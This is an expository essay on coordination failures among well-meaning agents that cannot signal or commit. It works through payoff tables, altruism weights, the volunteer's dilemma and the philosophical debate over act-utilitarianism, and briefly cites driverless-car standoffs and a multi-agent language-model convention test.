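# Coordination failures among cooperative agents that cannot signal or commit

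## What it means for well-meaning agents to miscoordinate

Two cars meet on a stretch of road wide enough for one. Each driver stops to let the other through, so neither car moves. Game theorists call this a coordination failure, or miscoordination. The agents' choices do not fit together, and all the agents would be better off if they did. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Agents can miscoordinate without being selfish or stupid. Both drivers are being polite, and the cars could have passed if only one driver had stopped. The problem belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, but moral philosophers, experimental economists and, more recently, people who build teams of AI agents have also worked on it.

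*The Courtesy Game* (Heinrich, Meemann and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment based on the narrow road, with 120 participants. A driver who went while the other waited earned 20 points, and the one who waited earned 10. If both drove, they squeezed through slowly for 10 points each. If both waited, they earned nothing, an outcome the economists call a courtesy dilemma. This was rare, occurring in between 0% and about 4% of plays, depending on the version. The payoffs largely explain this, because driving never earned less than waiting, and about nine participants in ten drove in the opening round. Where driving into an occupied gap would cause a collision, it makes much more sense to wait, and to worry that the other driver will wait too.

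Driverless cars have produced scenes that look similar. California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* describes a November 2024 video in which two Waymo cars are stuck behind a delivery van and a third, apparently trying to pass the van from the other direction, has also stopped. The video illustrates the problem, but it does not show why each car stopped, so it cannot prove that courtesy or caution on both sides was the cause.

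### Games, best responses and equilibria

A game, in the technical sense, consists of agents, the actions open to each, and each agent's preferences over the possible combinations of actions. A payoff is a number that represents those preferences. Payoffs need not measure money or self-interest, so if an agent cares about its partner, its payoffs already include the partner's good. Osborne (2002) stresses in the textbook chapter *Nash Equilibrium* that agents in such a game choose "simultaneously" only in the sense that neither knows the other's choice when making its own. One may act on Monday and the other on Tuesday, as long as the second does not know what the first did.

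An agent's best response is the action with the best outcome for it, given what the other agent does. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which every agent is playing a best response, so none can gain by changing only its own action. Osborne requires that each agent choose well given what it believes about the others, and that those beliefs be correct. The second requirement is harder for agents that meet only once. Osborne supposes that correct beliefs come from long experience of playing the same game against many different opponents, and two strangers at a narrow gap may have no such experience.

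Agents can also randomise. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action, as if the agent rolled a private die to choose one. Since the dice are private, one agent's roll carries no information about the other's.

### The standard game

The simplest game that shows the whole difficulty has two agents and two options, A and B. Each cell below lists agent 1's payoff first.

| | Agent 2 chooses A | Agent 2 chooses B |
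|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses A** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1 chooses B** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Osborne uses the same numbers for two friends who want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Both matches are Nash equilibria. If both agents are at A, agent 2 would rather they were both at B, but moving there alone would cut its payoff from 1 to 0. Neither mismatch is an equilibrium, since either agent could fix it by switching, although if both switch, they mismatch again. There are therefore two stable outcomes, the equilibrium concept gives no way to choose between them, and the agents disagree about which is better.

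Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, derives a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies. Let q be the probability that agent 2 chooses A. Agent 1 then expects a payoff of 2q from choosing A and 1 − q from choosing B, so it should choose A if q is above 1/3 and B if q is below 1/3. It is willing to randomise only if q = 1/3, which means that agent 2 chooses its own favourite, B, with probability 2/3. By the same reasoning, agent 1 chooses A with probability 2/3.

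Both agents choose A with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, and both choose B with the same probability, so the coordination rate, the share of plays that end in a match, is 4/9. Each agent's expected payoff is 2 × 2/9 + 1 × 2/9 = 2/3.

An agent that always gave way to a partner that always insisted would earn 1 every time. Its partner would always earn more, but the agent would still do better than it does under this even-handed arrangement. It cannot just resolve to give way, though, because if its partner resolved to do the same, both would earn nothing.

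The same result holds for payoffs other than 2 and 1. Suppose an agent's favourite match pays a, its less-liked match pays b, and a mismatch pays nothing. In the mixed equilibrium, each agent chooses its favourite with probability a/(a + b) and expects a payoff of ab/(a + b), which is always less than b. *Mixed Strategies*, an open textbook chapter, finds the same for a couple choosing between baseball and ballet, in a version where going to one's favourite alone still has some value. They end up apart more than half the time, and both do worse on average than if they went together to the event they like less.

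This equilibrium is worth taking seriously, bad as it is, because it is the only one of the three that treats the two agents alike. The rule "Agent 1 gets its way" works well for agents that know which of them is agent 1, but two copies of one program with nothing to tell them apart cannot follow it. If each copy picks its own favourite with probability p, the coordination rate is 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2, reached at p = 1/2. Self-interested agents would not sustain even that rate, because an agent whose partner tosses a fair coin does best to always choose its own favourite.

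### Four structures

Rapoport (1967), in *Exploiter, leader, hero, and martyr*, counted 78 different games with two agents and two options each, even when payoffs only rank the outcomes, so any short list is selective. For coordination failures, four structures are worth distinguishing because the agents lack something different in each.

In pure matching, the agents need to make the same choice but have no stake in which one it is. The usual example is driving on the left or the right. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) includes a small test of this kind with two copies of GPT-3.5, an old language model. The researchers trained one copy on the American practice of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and the other on a convention of pulling over to the left, which they attributed to India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with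 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. The result was predictable given the opposite conventions, but it shows that two models can fail together even when each follows its own rule competently.

Agents who act on moral principles can also miscoordinate. *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) considers "Kantian" players, who choose the action that would be best if everyone chose it. When two actions tie for best, one player may pick the first and the other the second. In the paper's example, this split is worse for both players than any other outcome. The paper also proves that, across games, there is no upper limit to how much worse such a split can be relative to the best outcome.

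In Hi-Lo there are again two matches, but one is better for everybody. Suppose two colleagues must save their work on the same server. Matching on the fast server is worth 2 to each, matching on the slow one is worth 1, and failing to match is worth nothing. Both choosing the fast server is a Nash equilibrium, but so is both choosing the slow one, because a colleague who is certain that the other will use the slow server should use it too. The better match stands out, which helps by making it a focal point, an option that each agent expects the other to choose. In the better-known Stag Hunt, a hunter can either join a hunt for a stag, which fails unless everyone takes part, or safely catch a hare alone. Hi-Lo has no such safe choice, so caution gives nobody a reason to settle for the slow server.

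The standard game is traditionally called Battle of the Sexes. Both agents want to match, but each prefers a different match. Osborne gives the example of two merging firms that use different computer systems. The firms would do better sharing either system than running both, but each would prefer to share the one it already has.

Finally, some games require the agents to choose differently. At the narrow gap, one car has to drive and the other has to wait. Suppose that going first is worth 2, going second is worth 1, and both driving or both waiting is worth nothing. This is the standard game with new labels. Let A stand for "car 1 goes first" and B for "car 2 goes first". Car 1 chooses A by driving and car 2 chooses A by waiting, so the payoff table above still applies, as does the 4/9 figure. But identical agents fare differently at the gap. Two copies of a program that always picks the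 option called A will match perfectly in the standard game. At the gap, two copies of a program that always drives will block each other, and two copies of a program that always waits will never go through. Such agents need symmetry breaking, which is anything that leads otherwise identical agents to take different roles.

Researchers use the word "miscoordination" in different ways. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reserves it for agents with identical preferences over outcomes, and classifies avoidable losses between agents with partly different preferences as "conflict". By that definition, a mismatch in the Battle of the Sexes is a conflict. Experimental economists are less strict. In *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues call the game a coordination problem, which people in their laboratory solved best when only one of the two players could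 send messages. The wider usage seems more helpful to a designer, because the two merging firms and the two polite drivers are stuck for the same reason, which is that neither side knows what the other will do.

### Three ways to end up mismatched

The standard game has two mismatched cells, which look different to the agents. In one, mutual insistence, agent 1 chooses A and agent 2 chooses B, so each holds to its own favourite. In one set of simulations in *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), two agents of the same type settled into this position in a Battle of the Sexes and earned zero. The same insistence served that type of agent well against partners that learned from experience, because those partners adapted to it.

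If agent 1 chooses B and agent 2 chooses A, each has picked the other's favourite. This is mutual deference, which in the road example means that both cars wait.

An observer needs at least two rounds to detect uncoordinated concessions. Suppose agent 1 insists on A and agent 2 insists on B. Both notice the mismatch and give way, so agent 1 moves to B, agent 2 moves to A, and they still do not match. Either concession would have succeeded if the other agent had stayed put. If both agents follow the rule "switch after a mismatch", they will keep swapping indefinitely, and an observer who sees only one round will record insistence or deference depending on which round it was.

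These patterns describe agents' choices, and inferring motives from them is risky. In the mixed equilibrium, 5/9 of plays end in a mismatch. Four-fifths of those look like mutual insistence and one-fifth look like mutual deference, though the agents are only choosing at random. Choosing the partner's favourite doesn't require kindness either, since a wholly selfish agent 1 will choose B whenever it thinks the chance of agent 2 choosing A is below one in three.

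### Why this is not the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known example of failed cooperation, the problem is temptation. Two suspects can each stay quiet or inform on the other. With Osborne's payoffs, both get 2 if both stay quiet and 1 if both inform. If only one informs, the informer gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each suspect gets more by informing, whatever the other does, so knowing in advance that the other will stay quiet doesn't reduce the temptation.

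In the standard game, the same information solves the problem. If either agent learns what the other will choose, it will match that choice, because matching is its best response. A mismatch can occur when both agents choose sensibly given their beliefs but at least one of them believes something false. Such agents meet the Nash equilibrium requirement that each choose a best response to its beliefs, but not the requirement that those beliefs be correct.

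The distinction is not always visible from outside, as one of Osborne's exercises shows. Two people board a bus with two cramped seats free, side by side. Each would be most comfortable sitting alone, less comfortable sitting beside the other, and least comfortable standing. Suppose that each ranks the outcomes by the other's comfort and, out of politeness, would rather stand than sit while the other stands. Each then stands whatever the other does, either to give the other more room or to be polite. So both stand, although each would prefer, for the sake of the other's comfort, that both sat. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma between altruists, even though it looks like mutual deference. Knowing what the other passenger will do would not change either one's choice.

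### What "no way to signal" and "no way to commit" rule out

Agents cannot signal when nothing one of them does before choosing can inform the other. This rules out messages, as well as flashing the headlights or creeping forward a few inches if the other driver could read it in time. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* predicts that situations without signaling will become less common as AI systems get better at communicating, but will persist where decisions take a split second or the available channels are too burdensome to use.

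Commitment differs from talk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates it with Cortez, who burned his ships on landing in Mexico so that his soldiers could not retreat, and made sure that the Aztecs saw it. A commitment must be both binding and visible, because an agent that only announces a choice can go back on it, and the partner of an agent that fixes its choice in secret still has to guess. If agent 1 could lock itself into A in full view of agent 2, the two would immediately match on A in the standard game.

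Agents that cannot signal or commit must rely on what they knew beforehand. For example, two drivers who meet at a narrow gap on a hill can get through without gesturing if both have learned that the car going uphill has priority and each is confident that the other learned the same rule.

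## Working out when concern for the other agent causes the failure

When two well-meaning agents fail to match, their concern for each other is sometimes the cause, but often two selfish agents would have failed just as badly. A designer can usually calculate which is the case before running any agents.

Start with the material payoffs, meaning what each agent gets from each outcome before anyone's concern for anyone else comes in. These might be money, time saved or points on a task. Then pick an altruism weight, α, which is the share of an agent's goal that goes to the other's payoff, and replace each agent's payoff with

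(1 − α) × its own material payoff + α × the other's material payoff.

A selfish agent has α = 0, an agent that counts both equally has α = 1/2, and an agent that counts only the other has α = 1. The last step is to find the equilibria again and compare them with those for selfish agents.

Published figures need converting to α first, because researchers use different scales. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) weighs an agent's own cost against the total cost to all agents, including that agent, so its maximum weight of 1 corresponds to α = 1/2 here. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) adds a multiple of the other agent's payoff to the agent's own, so a multiple of 1 corresponds to α = 1/2 and a multiple of 1/3 to α = 1/4.

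### The standard game

Applied to the standard game, the formula gives these payoffs:

| | Agent 2 chooses A | Agent 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses A** | 2 − α, 1 + α | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1 chooses B** | 0, 0 | 1 + α, 2 − α |

Both matches are equilibria at every α, because an agent that deviates from a match on its own always ends up with nothing. Concern for the other agent therefore neither creates nor removes the coordination problem.

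Concern for the other agent does change the mixed equilibrium. Repeating the earlier calculation with the new payoffs shows that agent 1 is indifferent between A and B when agent 2 chooses A with probability (1 + α)/3. By symmetry, each agent chooses its own favourite with probability (2 − α)/3 and the other's favourite with probability (1 + α)/3. The probability of matching on A is the product of these two probabilities, as is the probability of matching on B, so the coordination rate is 2(2 − α)(1 + α)/9.

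| α | Coordination rate | Mutual insistence | Mutual deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 4/9 |

Purely selfish and purely selfless agents match equally often and differ only in how they miss. Agents that count both payoffs equally (α = 1/2) match slightly more often, because they don't care which match they reach and so have no reason to favour either option. The improvement is larger where the agents disagree more. If the favourite match paid 9 and the other match paid 1, selfish agents would match 18% of the time, while agents at α = 1/2 would still match half the time.

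These rates describe agents that take the other's likely choice into account. A naive altruist considers only that the other prefers B, so it chooses B. Two such agents choose each other's favourites every time and never match. Their mistake is ignoring what the other is likely to choose, rather than wanting the other to have its favourite. Even an agent with α = 1 would do best to choose its own favourite if it expected its partner to defer. Lowering α doesn't fix the mistake, because agents that simply choose whichever match they like best will both defer at any α above 1/2 and both insist at any α below it. The philosophers Regan, Hodgson and Mackie and the economists Alger and Weibull looked at what question an agent should ask before it acts, rather than how much weight it gives the other.

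Unequal concern, by contrast, can make coordination easier. Suppose agent 1 is selfish and agent 2 cares only about agent 1. Both now rank matching on A first, worth 2 to each, and matching on B second, worth 1 to each. This is a Hi-Lo game, where the better match stands out to both. A considerate agent may therefore coordinate better with a selfish partner than with a copy of itself, if each knows whom the other cares about.

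### When concern adds a worse equilibrium

In other games, concern for the other agent creates the problem. *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (Corts, 2006) uses a simple model to show that altruistic agents can face coordination problems where selfish agents would face none. Suppose two students are preparing for an exam graded on a curve. If they are selfish, the only equilibrium is for both to study. If they are altruistic, there is also an equilibrium in which neither studies and both are worse off.

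Suppose each student gets 3 if both study and 2 if neither does. If only one studies, that student gets 3 and the other gets 0. A selfish student studies whatever the other does, since 3 beats both 2 and 0. But suppose each student cares about the other's payoff as much as their own. If neither is studying, a student who started would gain 1 and the other would lose 2, so neither starts, and both get 2 when they could have had 3. If each student puts weight α on the other's payoff and 1 − α on their own, neither studying becomes an equilibrium once α passes 1/3.

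Rationalizability is a weaker standard than equilibrium. An action is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about the other agent that is consistent with the other being rational, believing the first agent is rational, and so on. Studying is the only rationalizable action for the selfish students, but both actions are rationalizable for the altruists, because each is the best response when the other student does the same. One altruist may therefore study while the other doesn't, for a total of 3, which is less than the total when both study or neither does. This matters for agents that meet only once. The risk is limited here, because an altruist with α = 1/2 should study if it thinks the chance of the other studying is above one in four.

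A little algebra shows when concern has this effect in symmetric games with two agents and two options, meaning games that look the same from both sides. Call the options X and Y, and use these letters for an agent's material payoff:

| | The other chooses X | The other chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent chooses X** | R | S |
| **The agent chooses Y** | T | P |

If its partner chooses X, an agent gains R − T + α(T − S) by also choosing X. If its partner chooses Y, it gains P − S − α(T − S) by also choosing Y. When both gains are positive, the game has two equilibria in which the agents choose the same option. When both are negative, it has two equilibria in which they choose different options. When the signs differ, one option is best whatever the other agent does, so the agents have no coordination problem.

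When α rises, one gain goes up by exactly as much as the other goes down, so their sum, R + P − S − T, stays fixed. The generous option, meaning the one that leaves the other agent better off than oneself in a mismatch, becomes more attractive. In the exam example, not studying is the generous option, but matching on it is worse than matching on studying, so altruism does damage.

Altruism removes a coordination problem when the generous option is also the better match and a lone generous act does enough good. Suppose two colleagues can each write notes on a shared project. They get 6 each if both write and 2 each if neither does. If only one writes, the writer gets 0 and the reader gets 5. Selfish colleagues have two equilibria, one where both write and one where neither does, because nobody wants to be the only writer. If each colleague instead gives weight α to the other's payoff and 1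 − α to their own, then above α = 2/5 writing is best whatever the other does, and only the equilibrium where both write remains. In Hi-Lo, the two agents get equal payoffs in every outcome, including a mismatch, where both get nothing, so altruism changes nothing.

The exam problem gets worse with more agents. Suppose ten users split the cost of a network link that costs 100, although a link costing 5 could serve them all. A selfish user, who pays 10, would switch to the cheaper link. A user who wants to minimise everyone's total cost would stay, because switching alone raises the total from 100 to 105. Chen and colleagues prove that in such cost-sharing games, the worst equilibrium can become arbitrarily bad compared with the best possible outcome as agents approach equal concern for all. In a standard model of traffic, where each road slows down in proportion to its users, the worst equilibrium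 can cost 2.5 times the lowest possible total when agents are selfish and 3 times when they care equally about everyone. Their upper bound on the cost of the best equilibrium falls from twice the lowest possible total to exactly that total.

The effect isn't universal. When every driver picks a single road from the same set, the worst-case ratio for equilibria without randomising falls from 4/3 to 1. But the cost-sharing example supports the argument in *The problem of social order* (van de Rijt and Macy, 2009) that rational altruists can fail to do what is best for everyone, and that egoism is sometimes needed to prevent this.

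### Full concern, partial concern and beliefs

When both agents are full altruists, who count everyone equally (α = 1/2), the outcome with the highest total welfare is always an equilibrium. Each agent's payoff is half the total, so neither can gain by leaving that outcome. The remaining difficulty is getting both agents to choose it.

Agents that care about each other but favour themselves have no such guarantee. Corts shows that they can do worse than selfish agents even without a coordination problem. In an invented example of this, agent 1 can share its data with agent 2, which lowers agent 1's own payoff by 1. Agent 2 can run a light job or a heavy one, and the heavy one slows agent 1 down.

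| | Agent 2 runs a light job | Agent 2 runs a heavy job |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 keeps its data** | 8, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Agent 1 shares its data** | 7, 4 | 0, 8 |

When the agents are selfish, agent 1 doesn't share and agent 2 runs the light job, for a total of 9. At α = 1/3, agent 1 cares enough to share, but agent 2 doesn't care enough to refrain from the heavy job that the data makes worthwhile, so the total falls to 8. At α = 1/2, agent 1 shares and agent 2 runs the light job, for a total of 11. Each version has only one equilibrium, so the agents at α = 1/3 would be helped by more concern for each other but not by better coordination.

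*Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (Hill, Brown and Paarporn, 2024) studies large populations that mix selfish agents with altruists, who try to raise total welfare. It proves that, in symmetric games with two options, adding altruists can lower welfare in equilibrium only if R + P is greater than S + T and there are enough altruists. In the paper's example, a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 21, S = 1, T = 22 and P = 20, selfish agents all defect and get 20. If everyone is an altruist, then in equilibrium either all cooperate and get 21, all defect and get 20, or about 47% cooperate and the average payoff is about 16.

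That last equilibrium is unstable. If slightly more than 47% cooperate, every altruist does better by cooperating, and if slightly fewer do, every altruist does better by defecting. Agents that could observe each other and adjust would soon move away from it. Agents that meet once and can't adjust are at greater risk of failing to coordinate, since nothing pushes their first guesses towards either match.

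The same inequality appears in Hashidate's work on agents that don't know how altruistic their partners are. With R = 1, P = 0, S = −2 and T = 2, a selfish agent always defects. Hashidate lets each agent's altruism vary between α = 1/4 and α = 1/2 on the present scale, and finds two equilibria for the same agents and payoffs. Either everyone cooperates or everyone defects, depending on what they expect of each other. Concern creates a coordination problem here by adding a better equilibrium, so agents that all defect are no worse off than selfish ones.

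The bad equilibrium in this example also looks fragile. By Hashidate's formula, if agents expect 10% of others to cooperate, about 14% will want to. If they then expect 14%, 20% will want to, and the share keeps rising towards 100%. A little evidence of good will might be enough to move agents out of the bad equilibrium, although this depends on how altruism is distributed across the population.

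### Two people who both make the sacrifice

The best-known story of altruistic miscoordination is O. Henry's "The Gift of the Magi" (1905). Della sells her hair to buy a chain for Jim's watch, while Jim sells the watch to buy combs for her hair. In *The Gift of the Magi*, the economist John Kay treats the story as a game with several equilibria, in which each gift is useful only if the recipient keeps the treasure it goes with. *Modelling Altruistic Behaviour* also builds a game from a short story about a husband and wife who each choose self-sacrifice. It argues that sacrificing for others, usually a virtue, can become a social vice when everybody does it without coordinating.

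To apply the procedure to the story, suppose that selling a treasure lowers its owner's payoff by 1 and that a usable gift raises the recipient's by 3. If neither sells, both get 0. If one sells, the seller gets −1 and the other gets 3. If both sell, both get −1. A selfish couple keep their treasures. Once α passes 1/4, there are two pure equilibria, one where only Della sells and one where only Jim does. If they can't arrange who sells, each sells with probability (4α − 1)/3 in the mixed equilibrium.

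| α | Chance that each sells | Chance that both sell | Couple's average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 2/3 |
| 3/4 | 2/3 | 4/9 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

Partners who care about each other as much as themselves sometimes both sell, but on average they still do better than a selfish couple. That advantage disappears when α reaches 3/4, and above that, couples do worse than a selfish couple. With these numbers, the harm comes from each partner caring more about the other than about themselves.

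Coordination problems can arise without altruism, and Kay gives the example of selfish drivers, who also have to agree on a side of the road. Kay concludes that altruism is not the root of Della and Jim's problem, but this is too hasty, because a selfish Della and Jim would have had nothing to coordinate. Kay also doubts that talking would have helped, as each might have insisted on making the sacrifice. Talking does change these rates in some games, but Kay's doubt is reasonable for a couple with α near 1, who both want to be the giver.

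A more basic objection is that the outcome of the story may not be a failure. As Kay points out, O. Henry calls the couple wise, and their sacrifices deepen their love. *The Altruists' Dilemma* (2004) argues that Kay Mathiesen, who had proposed an altruistic variation on the Prisoner's Dilemma, misread the story and left out altruism in its full sense. The objection affects the first step of the procedure, because if Della and Jim value having made the sacrifice, that value belongs in the payoffs. If it is large enough, both selling is a good outcome, and an analyst who counts only watches and combs will mistake it for a failure.

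### When somebody has to act

Concern for others is most useful in the volunteer's dilemma. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game in which one volunteer is enough to provide something that benefits everybody. Each agent receives b if anyone acts and nothing if nobody does. Each agent that acts loses c, which is less than b. Each would rather somebody else acted, but would act if nobody else was going to.

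If two agents are selfish, each gets b − c for certain by acting, and gets b by waiting only if the other acts. Acting and waiting have equal expected value when the other agent stays idle with probability c/b. If c/b = 1/2, each stays idle half the time, and the chance that nobody acts is 1/4.

If each agent counts both payoffs equally, acting when the other is idle produces 2b for the pair, still at cost c. Each agent is then indifferent between acting and staying idle when the other stays idle with probability c/(2b), or 1/4, so the chance that nobody acts falls to 1/16. *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group* (Archetti, 2009) derives the same result for animals that decide whether to warn relatives about a predator, with genetic relatedness as the weight on the others' payoffs.

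The coordination rate would be misleading here. The stable outcomes are those in which exactly one agent acts. With b = 2 and c = 1, their share falls from 1/2 among selfish agents to 3/8 among agents that weigh both payoffs equally, because the considerate agents more often both act. But the average total payoff rises from 2 to 2.25, because duplicated effort wastes only c, while inaction loses the benefit for both agents. The total would be 3 if the agents could arrange for exactly one to act. At α = 1 both always act, and the total drops back to 2.

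Concern helps more in larger groups. With c/b = 0.3, Archetti calculates that the chance of nobody acting rises from 9% with two selfish agents to 26% with ten and 29% with fifty, as each relies more on the rest. If every agent counts all the others as much as itself, Archetti's formula gives about 2% for two agents, 2% for ten and 0.5% for fifty. This assumes the harm to each agent stays the same as the group grows. When a larger group means less harm to each agent, Archetti finds the risk usually rises again beyond some size, even among close relatives.

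People also differ in why they help. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, gave $10 to every member of a small group except one, and let the others volunteer to give up $1 or $4 to help the one who got nothing. Only the first volunteer paid. Between 15% and 36% of participants volunteered at the first possible instant, depending on the cost and on whether volunteers got public recognition. Bergstrom and colleagues infer that these people wanted to be the one who helped. They estimate that another 15% to 38% would help only if nobody else did.

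The α formula describes last-resort helpers reasonably well, because they care about the result and not about who produces it. It does not capture eager helpers, who also value acting themselves. Eager helpers are very useful in the volunteer's dilemma, where one is enough and an extra one does little harm. But two eager helpers would be the worst pair in Della and Jim's position, because a second sacrifice ruins the first.

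### A short test

These steps separate the cases:

1. Find the equilibria at α = 0 and at the agents' actual α. If they are the same, as in the standard game, selfish agents would face the same coordination problem.
2. If concern has added an equilibrium, compare its total material payoff with the selfish one. A lower total means that concern has made a new failure possible, as with the students. If the total is higher, concern has created an opportunity that the agents may miss.
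3. If there are several equilibria, work out what the agents would earn on average in the mixed one, and compare that with what selfish agents would earn. This shows whether concern is worth having even when the agents can't coordinate. If there is only one equilibrium and its total is below the selfish total, look for partial concern that one agent's choice exploits.
4. Compare the prediction with what the agents actually do. In the standard game, no value of α that both agents share puts the mixed-equilibrium coordination rate below 4/9. If a pair almost never matches, look at how the agents form expectations about each other before changing how much they care.

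## Choosing what each agent should ask: my best act or our best plan

In Hi-Lo the agents already want the same outcome, so making them care more about each other changes nothing. Whether they reach that outcome can depend on what each one asks before acting. An agent might ask which of its own acts would have the best results, given what the other will probably do. Or it might ask which combination of acts would be best for both, and then do its part. These questions can lead to different choices even when payoffs and goodwill are the same. Since the 1960s philosophers have argued about whether rational, well-meaning agents can coordinate without asking the second question.

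### Hodgson's problem

Sugden, in *On David Gauthier’s Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, credits David Hodgson with noticing the puzzle in a 1967 book, and illustrates it with football. Player A has the ball and can pass left or right. A's teammate B can run left or right to meet it, and they have no time to shout. The chance of a goal is 10% if both choose left, 11% if both choose right, and zero otherwise. At a team meeting the day before, the coach tells them both to choose right if this situation comes up. A asks why, and the coach says that it gives the team its best chance of scoring. A answers that right is a good move only if B also goes right, and that the coach has given B no more reason than A to go right.

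The objection holds if A asks only what to do given B's likely choice. A should then go right if the chance of B going right is above 10/21, or about 48%. But that chance depends on what B expects A to do, which depends on what B thinks A expects B to do, and so on, and the payoffs do not determine it.

Hodgson's own players were act-utilitarians, who each choose the act with the best consequences for everyone. A rule-utilitarian instead follows the rule that would have the best consequences if everyone followed it, which in this game means going right. Many philosophers at the time thought rule-utilitarianism was a special case of act-utilitarianism, and Hodgson used the game to argue that it was not.

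Hodgson also argued that highly rational act-utilitarians could not use promises or statements. Suppose one of them tells another that a bridge is closed. The speaker has a reason to tell the truth only if the hearer will believe it, and the hearer has a reason to believe it only if the speaker has a reason to tell the truth, so neither has a reason to begin with. peped's *Summary* (2015) of the debate quotes Hodgson's general charge that acting on the act-utilitarian principle would probably have worse consequences than following more specific moral rules, even if everyone applied the principle correctly.

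The philosopher David Lewis replied in 1972 that Hodgson had tacitly assumed these utilitarians know only the premises stated in the example, according to the abstract on PhilArchive. Agents who also know, for example, that the people around them usually speak truthfully have a basis for expecting the truth. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that such expectations presuppose that people can already tell the truth and keep agreements, which is what Hodgson was asking about. The objection is fair if the question is how truthfulness could begin, but it does not show that act-utilitarians who already have the habit would lose it.

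Peter Singer and J. L. Mackie tried to show that the habit of telling and believing the truth would start by itself. If a hearer is even slightly more likely to take a remark as true than as false, the speaker has a slight reason to be truthful, which makes the hearer more likely still to believe it. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, answers that the hearer might ignore the remark, in which case the process never starts. Mackie had imagined two people about to collide on a pavement, one of whom calls out "Go to your left!" Regan says he would obey, but only because he and Mackie live where people use speech to communicate. Without that practice, it would be more reasonable to think that Mackie was just making noise. Regan claims less than Hodgson did. He thinks act-utilitarians may well be able to use promises and statements, but that being act-utilitarians does not guarantee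 it.

### When everyone acts rightly and the result is second best

Regan's main example has two agents, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button and cannot influence each other. Each outcome is scored by its value for the whole world, so the agents have no conflict of interest.

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

Suppose neither pushes. If Whiff alone had pushed, the value would have dropped from 6 to 0, so not pushing was the best act open to Whiff. The same is true of Poof. Both have done what act-utilitarianism requires, yet the outcome is worth 4 less than the best one. If both had pushed, they would also have done what it requires. Regan calls the principle "indeterminate" because agents can follow it perfectly and still produce outcomes of different value.

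Whiff and Poof matched when neither pushed, unlike two drivers who both wait. If each expected the other not to push, each was right. A tester who recorded only the coordination rate would count this as a success, so tests that use Hi-Lo games need to record which match the agents reached.

The best outcome is always possible when everyone follows act-utilitarianism, for the same reason that the highest total is always an equilibrium among full altruists. Regan thought that critics and defenders of act-utilitarianism had been talking past each other because hardly anyone distinguished this claim from the claim that universal compliance guarantees the best outcome.

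Gerald Barnes, another philosopher, suggested an example with higher stakes. In Regan's version, a dictator rules 1,000 people. An uprising of 500 would succeed, but the dictator would execute everyone who joined a smaller one. If nobody rebels, each person has acted rightly by act-utilitarian standards, since a lone rebel would die for nothing. Jan Narveson replied that somebody should start the uprising by dashing through the streets with a gun. Regan points out that this helps only if others follow. They might not, even if everyone wants an uprising, because each person might believe that the others are too selfish or cautious to join.

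### Whether rationality and goodwill are enough

Mackie expected two agents to "act, even independently, as if their choices were concerted" if they are rational, want the best for everyone, understand the situation and know all this about each other.

Regan doesn't deny that Whiff and Poof should obviously push, but Mackie's argument never derives this from the act-utilitarian principle. If Poof does not push, for whatever reason, the principle requires Whiff not to push either. The altruistic students in Corts's exam model are in a similar position, no matter how rational and well-meaning they know each other to be.

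Each agent could treat the other's choice as a coin toss. Pushing is then worth 5 on average and not pushing is worth 3, so both push. Regan shows that this works only because of the particular payoffs. Suppose the outcome when Whiff alone pushes is worth 5 instead of 0. Whiff now expects 7.5 from pushing and 3 from not pushing, so Whiff pushes. Poof expects 5 from pushing and 5.5 from not pushing, so Poof doesn't. They end up with 5, half of the 10 they would have got by both pushing, although both know all the payoffs and want the same thing.

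Agents in identical positions do not always do best by acting alike. Suppose the outcome is worth 3 if Whiff and Poof both push, 4 if exactly one pushes and nothing if neither does. If they reason that they should do the same thing because their positions are identical, they will both push and get 3 instead of 4. The problem is worse for the cars at the narrow gap, where any identical pair of choices is worth nothing.

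Mackie was probably right about what sensible agents would do in Whiff and Poof's position, but left out the step from "pushing together is best" to "I should push".

### Gauthier's extra principle

The philosopher David Gauthier conceded in 1975 that act-utilitarianism alone does not settle Hi-Lo, and proposed a Principle of Coordination to supplement it. Sugden (1993), in *Thinking as a Team*, sets out its three conditions. The outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, no other outcome can make somebody better off and nobody worse off, and everybody must prefer it to every other Nash equilibrium. If an outcome meets all three, it is rational for each agent to do its part to bring it about.

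In Hi-Lo the better match meets these conditions, so both agents choose it. Gauthier thought the principle was in the spirit of act-utilitarianism, because each agent still considers only the consequences of particular acts and tries to do the most good.

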